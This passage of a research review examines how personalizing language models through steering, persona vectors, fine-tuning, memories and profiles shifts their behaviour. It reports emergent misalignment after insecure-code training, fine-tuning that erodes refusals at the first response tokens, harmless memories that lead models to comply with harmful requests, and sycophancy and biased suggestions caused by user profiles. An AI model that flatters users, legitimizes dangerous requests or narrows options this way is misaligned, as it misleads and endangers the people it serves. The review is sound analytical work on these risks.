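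Hoppe and colleagues have weaker evidence against fine-tuning. A DPO model hardly moved from the baseline on the same profile, but it was trained on short sentences written by Gemini 3 Pro, while steering used BIG5-CHAT text. They did not test whether separately fine-tuned traits combine. Controlling each trait independently may also be unrealistic, because the Big Five traits are correlated in people.

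### Too much steering weakens the trait

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, including personality traits, pirate speech and imitations of famous scientists. They tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. For most behaviors, expression rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength, then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question kept falling as strength increased, to nearly zero at the highest strengths.

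One reason for the peak may be that a badly disrupted model can no longer write sentences that express anything. PsySET's results for steering in all layers show an earlier stage of this disruption, in which coherence falls while the target emotion is still becoming more common. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues raised the strength from 0.55 to 0.80, the share of open answers showing the emotion rose from 72.7% to 92.4%, but coherence dropped from 4.0 to 1.7, so a developer who measured only the emotion would choose the worse setting.

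Too much steering can also make answers annoying even when the text is still coherent. Zhu and colleagues describe a conscientious, introverted user who asks for advice on a job interview. At a steering strength of 4, which they consider best, the model gives a structured list that suggests practicing alone first. At 7, it recommends a spreadsheet of possible questions, a trial run of the journey, and a notepad with two pens.

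The best steering strength differs between models. In PsySET, the useful range was about 3 to 9 for Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 for Qwen3 4B, and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma 3 4B, and the best layers also differed. Bas and Novak found that the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviors would respond well to steering (the correlation was −0.05). For the one persona they show in detail, a vegan, more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

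Steering also works better for some behaviors than others. Bas and Novak report an average score for personality traits of 90.8 out of 100 with steering and 87.9 with prompts on the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompts 89.1. They suggest that steering can change the model's manner but does not retrieve the facts needed to imitate a particular person. The high score for personality is hard to reconcile with their test of different steering strengths, in which personality traits peaked lower than personas such as the pirate. Across all behaviors, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts.

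### Steering that imitates a prompt

Most steering methods add the same shift to the model's activations at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model answer with a prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy. They then ran the same answer through the model without that prompt and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Unlike a constant shift, the prompt had changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A constant shift strong enough for the important tokens may therefore disrupt the rest.

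Their method learns how strongly to steer each token:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot A + b)\,z$$

Here $A$ stands for the activations at one token, $z$ is the direction for the trait, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. The weights $w$ and the number $b$ determine how much of the shift that token receives, which can be zero. In one version, training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the steered activations match those produced by the prompt, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers can leave out answers in which the prompt failed, so that the steering does not learn those failures.

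Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among coherent answers, and compared well with prompting on two of them, including one for personas. Results from constant steering may therefore understate what steering can do. However, this version learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, so it needs a prompt that already produces the trait.

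## Effects on safety, accuracy and untrained traits

Changing a model's weights can affect every request, including those that have nothing to do with the trained trait or the user. DITTO, for example, taught a model one author's style and made it much worse at coding. A prompt or a stored memory affects only the requests that include it, so its side effects are easier to contain, but they can still be serious. Even without any weight changes, models given information about the user have produced less accurate, more flattering and less safe answers.

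DPO on BIG5-CHAT lowered some reasoning scores, and training reward models led to a personalization tax. Training can also shift traits that nobody meant to change.

### Persona vectors: predicting unwanted traits from the training data

Fine-tuning for one purpose can make a model more sycophantic, or more likely to make things up, without the developer noticing. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a way to measure such shifts and predict some of them. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An automated procedure uses the description to produce two groups of answers, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups, the same kind of direction that activation steering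 uses.

Chen and colleagues also used the vector to monitor fine-tuning by measuring how far a model's activations moved along it. They found that this movement correlated strongly with the change in the model's behavior.

To predict a shift before training, they compared each example response with the response the model would have written to the same prompt. Suppose the example responses average 3.0 along the sycophancy vector. If the model's own responses average 2.8, training should change little. If its own responses average 0.5, training will probably make the model more sycophantic. The same comparison works for single examples, so a developer can remove the worst ones.

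A developer can also limit the shift by subtracting the vector after training or by adding it during training. If the added vector already supplies the sycophancy in the examples, training changes the weights less in that direction. When the developer then removes the vector, the model is less sycophantic than if it had been trained without it.

This could be useful for personality training, because data meant to teach agreeableness may also teach flattery. However, a persona vector can only detect a trait that someone has described. Chen and colleagues focused on malice, sycophancy and making things up, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. According to the textbook, later researchers used the same procedure to build vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait, so a developer could check a dataset for shifts in all five.

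### Training on subject-matter text

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked for shifts in personality after training on text about subjects other than personality. They made 11 versions of Llama 3 8B by continued pretraining, training each on about 69 million tokens from one to three sources, such as court opinions, medical papers, computer code or classic literature. They then gave each version a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

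All 11 versions scored between 2.91 and 3.16 on extraversion on a five-point scale, below the original model's 3.33, and all but one scored lower than the original on neuroticism. The researchers conclude that training on different subjects gives models stable personality profiles that shape how they solve problems.

The questionnaire scores support this only weakly. The original model's five averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. Picking answers at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the model may have had hardly any consistent personality to change. It was a base model with no instruction training, and Serapio-García and colleagues had found that such models give incoherent questionnaire answers. If each trait had about 200 items, the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 0.14. Only the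 largest shifts, of around 0.4 points, are clearly larger than that error.

The loss of ability is much clearer. The two tests each cover seven groups of subjects, and the trained versions scored below the original in 149 of 154 comparisons. Scores fell even on the subjects the versions were trained on. The version trained on medical papers and Wikipedia fell from 69.8% to 62.1% on MMLU's health questions, and the one trained on court opinions fell from 73.9% to 70.2% on law.

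Wang, Zhuang and Liu also report a "suppression advantage", in which models with weaker social traits reason better on complex tasks. Their correlations fit this poorly, since higher extraversion went with better MMLU-Pro scores in science and mathematics (0.43) and in social science (0.48). With about a dozen models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so neither correlation is reliable evidence for or against the advantage.

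The loss of ability is probably the more important finding for personalization. OPPU's tweet adapters also learn by predicting the next token of raw text, although they train on far less text and change far fewer weights.

### Role-play becomes less steady after training on code

Some of the largest unintended changes come from training on harmful examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that this training makes the model act like a character who would write such code. Costa and Vicente (2026) proposed in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that this training also damages the model's ability to play different characters.

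The experiment used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version was prompted to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, it rated 30 statements about moral values from 0 to 5, ten times each.

Costa and Vicente define robustness as

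$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average standard deviation of the ratings when the same character answers the same question repeatedly. Robustness in this sense fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Because $R$ is an inverse, a fall of 75% means that the spread of the answers became four times as large, and a fall of 60% means that it became two and a half times as large.

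Much of the variation in the ratings came from fine-tuning on code of either kind, but insecure code caused larger swings. After training on secure code, most of the answers that varied moved by only one point. GPT-4o gave ratings at least four points apart in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, 2 after secure code, and none before fine-tuning. The share of its ratings at either end of the scale also rose, from 19% before fine-tuning to 73% after insecure code and 48% after secure code.

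Robustness also fell when GPT-4o's characters answered the Big Five Inventory instead of the moral questionnaire, by 77% after training on insecure code and 57% after training on secure code. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU after training on insecure code, so a general loss of capability does not explain the result.

The effect of harmless training probably depends on how intensive it is. When Costa and Vicente used a lower learning rate and larger batches in a further experiment, training on good medical advice reduced robustness by 26% in two Qwen models, compared with 38% to 47% for harmful advice. The data also changed, so the new settings may not be why the drop was smaller than in the original experiment. But the original settings impaired at least one model, Qwen3. After training on secure code, the coherence of its open-ended answers fell from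 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100.

The experiment used prompts to create all 100 characters, so it does not show how further training would affect a trained trait, such as the sarcastic persona from *Open Character Training*. A trained trait might survive better than a prompted one because it does not depend on the model's skill at following a description, or worse because later training can overwrite it directly.

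The closest evidence concerns the ordinary assistant persona, which also comes from training. GPT-4o judged how well aligned the models' answers were when they were not playing a character:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

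After harmless training, the GPT models behaved as well as before, and the Qwen models behaved somewhat worse. The scores used here measure how well the assistant behaves, so they could stay high even if its personality changed.

The results are a more direct warning for developers who combine fine-tuning with prompting, because an adapter trained for an unrelated purpose might make a prompted persona less steady. In Chen's Myers–Briggs experiments, SFT with a supporting prompt resisted opposition best, but the training and the prompt called for the same personality.

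### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, even when the new data contain nothing openly harmful. To find the tokens responsible, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, compared a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the safe original and of a copy trained on harmful answers. The fine-tuned model had moved towards the harmful copy most strongly in the first few tokens of a response, where it replaced openings such as "I cannot" with ones that agreed to help.

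This is probably because custom data contain few refusals, so nearly every example trains the model to start by complying. Leaving the first five tokens of every response out of the loss improved safety but made the model worse at its intended task.

Their method, TOSS, chooses the tokens more carefully. It uses one reference model trained on harmful answers and another trained on good examples of the task, and gives each token in the custom data a score:

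$$S(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the harmful model gives the opening word "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the task model gives it 0.2. Its score is log 3, or 1.10. If "barbecue" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, its score is −1.61. TOSS removes the highest-scoring 10% of all tokens from the loss, so "Sure" is much more likely to be removed than "barbecue". The rest of the example still contributes to training.

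The next table compares TOSS with SEAL on Llama 3 8B. SEAL is an earlier method that removes whole examples. Each figure is the percentage of responses that GPT-4o preferred to those of a model trained by ordinary SFT on all the data, so 50 means no difference.

| Training data | Method | Safety, first test | Safety, second test | Intended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% harmful | SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
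| About 20% harmful | TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| Nothing openly harmful | SEAL | 51.8 | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| Nothing openly harmful | TOSS | 57.6 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

TOSS's larger safety gains came from data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful, unlike most people's emails or reviews. With harmless data, TOSS improved safety only slightly, and that dataset included examples picked because they were known to weaken safety. The gains are also all measured against ordinary SFT, so they do not show how much of the original model's safety TOSS preserved.

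Personality training might make it harder to choose which tokens to remove. A cheerful persona may begin most of its answers with "Of course!", which expresses the trait and trains the model to comply. Removing such tokens could weaken both the cheerfulness and the tendency to comply.

### Harmless memories can make a model less safe

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that personalization can make language models less safe even without training. They gave five models harmful requests, with and without memories of a user's earlier conversations. The memories were truthful and covered ordinary matters such as hobbies, work and plans. With each of the five memory systems tested, every model complied with more harmful requests on average than it did without memories.

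Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation. The model uses stored information about the user to find an innocent reason for the request, then answers as if that reason were the real one. The effect was strongest when the memories and the request shared a theme. Memory systems that stored detailed episodes tended to do worse than one that stored more abstract notes. Checking for this mistake before the model answered reduced the problem.

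### Personal history can distort facts

A user's history can also lead a model to answer factual questions incorrectly. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, half about a user and half about general facts. The researchers chose factual questions that resembled something in the user's history but whose answers were not in it. Three Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 9% to 40% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the model and how it received the history. In the tests with retrieved history, accuracy fell as the prompt included more of it.

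These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models were prompted to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, so a model that followed its instructions would often fail on a question that could not be answered from the history.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. Small language models played students who learned facts from larger models, and the students scored 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had a user's history. But the ordinary teachers were prompted to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation, while the personalized ones were prompted to give a concise answer based on the history. The less detailed explanations, rather than the personalization, may have lowered the scores.

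Sun and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the weights unchanged. A probe reads the model's activations at one layer and estimates whether the history is distorting a fact. If the estimate is high, the method removes the history's effect on the activations, and otherwise it makes only a small adjustment. On Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved history, factual accuracy rose from 8.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on questions about the user hardly changed (from 35.6% to 34.8%). The model already had the knowledge, but the history, or the instruction to rely on it, had kept the model from using that knowledge.

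### Hidden costs in 13 models that had no personal training

Sun's models were small and dated from 2024. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (This is a different Wang from the first author of *Experiences Build Characters*.) The researchers did not fine-tune any of them. They put personal information in the prompt, either as a profile of ten attributes such as age, health, profession and opinions, or as retrieved passages from past conversations, or both. Using 3,000 test cases, they measured three risks:

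- Irrelevant personalization means bringing up personal details that the question does not call for. When a retired police officer asked about gross domestic product, one model compared it to crime statistics.
- Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would be useful to the person. Asked about ways to earn extra money, a model suggested consulting less often to people in poor health, and steered women towards handicrafts.
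- Sycophantic bias means siding with the user's opinions, or failing to say when the user is at fault.

The next table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100, where a lower score means greater risk. The figures in parentheses are human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how useful the answers were.

| Information in the prompt | Avoiding irrelevant details | Including useful options | Avoiding sycophancy |
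|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 (3.1) | 81.3 (4.6) | 86.9 (3.9) |
| Profile | 50.9 (3.4) | 43.5 (4.5) | 30.9 (4.1) |
| Retrieved memories | 95.4 (3.8) | 55.0 (4.4) | 67.3 (4.0) |
| Both | 54.0 (3.6) | 39.6 (4.3) | 25.3 (3.8) |

The average degradations the paper highlights, 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, are the differences in points between the first and last rows. The profile caused most of the degradation, especially in the first and third scores. When Wang and colleagues reversed the opinion in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses also reversed.

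The models behind these averages differed widely. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. A profile had a comparatively small effect on accuracy, lowering scores by at most 4.3% in the three models tested on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

The researchers then had five of the models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This improved Claude Haiku 4.5's score for irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped less with the other risks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy score improved only from 14.9 to 34.0, far below the 99.8 it had without personal information. It is apparently harder for a model to ignore an opinion it has just read than to leave out a remark about someone's job.

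The study shows that personalization can cause all three problems without changing any weights. It is unknown whether a personal adapter would cause them to the same degree. A model with an adapter trained on someone's opinions might be just as sycophantic, with no profile in the prompt to explain why.

### Some of these changes may be what users want

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a behavior they count as a risk may be welcome. Someone seeking comfort from an assistant may want it to respond to their mood, though the same response would be out of place in an answer about economics. A short list of suggestions that suit the user can also be better than a long one that covers everything.

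The usefulness ratings partly support this view. Adding a profile cut the score for avoiding irrelevant details almost in half, but the raters found the answers slightly more useful (3.4 against 3.1). They also rated the more sycophantic answers generated with a profile slightly higher than the ordinary ones. However, the raters were not the people in the profiles, and an answer can seem useful without being good for the person. For example, a user who was at fault in a quarrel may be pleased by an answer that says they weren't.

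The argument is strongest for tone and taste. It is much weaker for preference narrowing when the user does not know what the model left out. For example, a person in poor health would probably object on learning that an assistant had stopped suggesting well-paid work. The argument does not justify answering factual questions falsely or helping with dangerous requests.

### Finding and undoing the harm

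| Cause | How to detect the harm | How to undo it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Run many kinds of tests with and without it | Remove the adapter | Everything it learned |
| Changes to the original weights | Run the same tests on a saved copy | Go back to the copy, or retrain | Everything learned since the copy |
| Memory | Repeat the request without the memory | Edit, delete or withhold it | As little as one fact |
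| Prompt or profile | Read it, then repeat the request without it | Rewrite it | As little as one instruction |
| Steering | Repeat the request at zero strength | Reduce the strength | Some or all of the trait |

Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, though an operator who has merged it into the original weights must subtract it or reload a saved copy. But removal discards everything the adapter learned, so a developer who wants to keep a user's writing style without the flattery has to retrain on filtered data, steer against the flattery, or send some requests to the original model.

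Fine-tuning can cause harm in areas unrelated to the training data, so a developer has to test widely. If one character serves all users, the developer can do this once before release, but thoroughly testing a separate adapter for each of a million users is hardly practical.

Memories and profiles are easier to change but may be harder to test in advance, because the harm depends on the combination of user and question. A safety test with an empty memory would have missed the problem Guo and colleagues found. Reading the stored memories would not have revealed it either, since each one was true and harmless. Deleting them would have made the assistant less useful for other requests, so it makes more sense to withhold a memory when it is not needed to answer a request.
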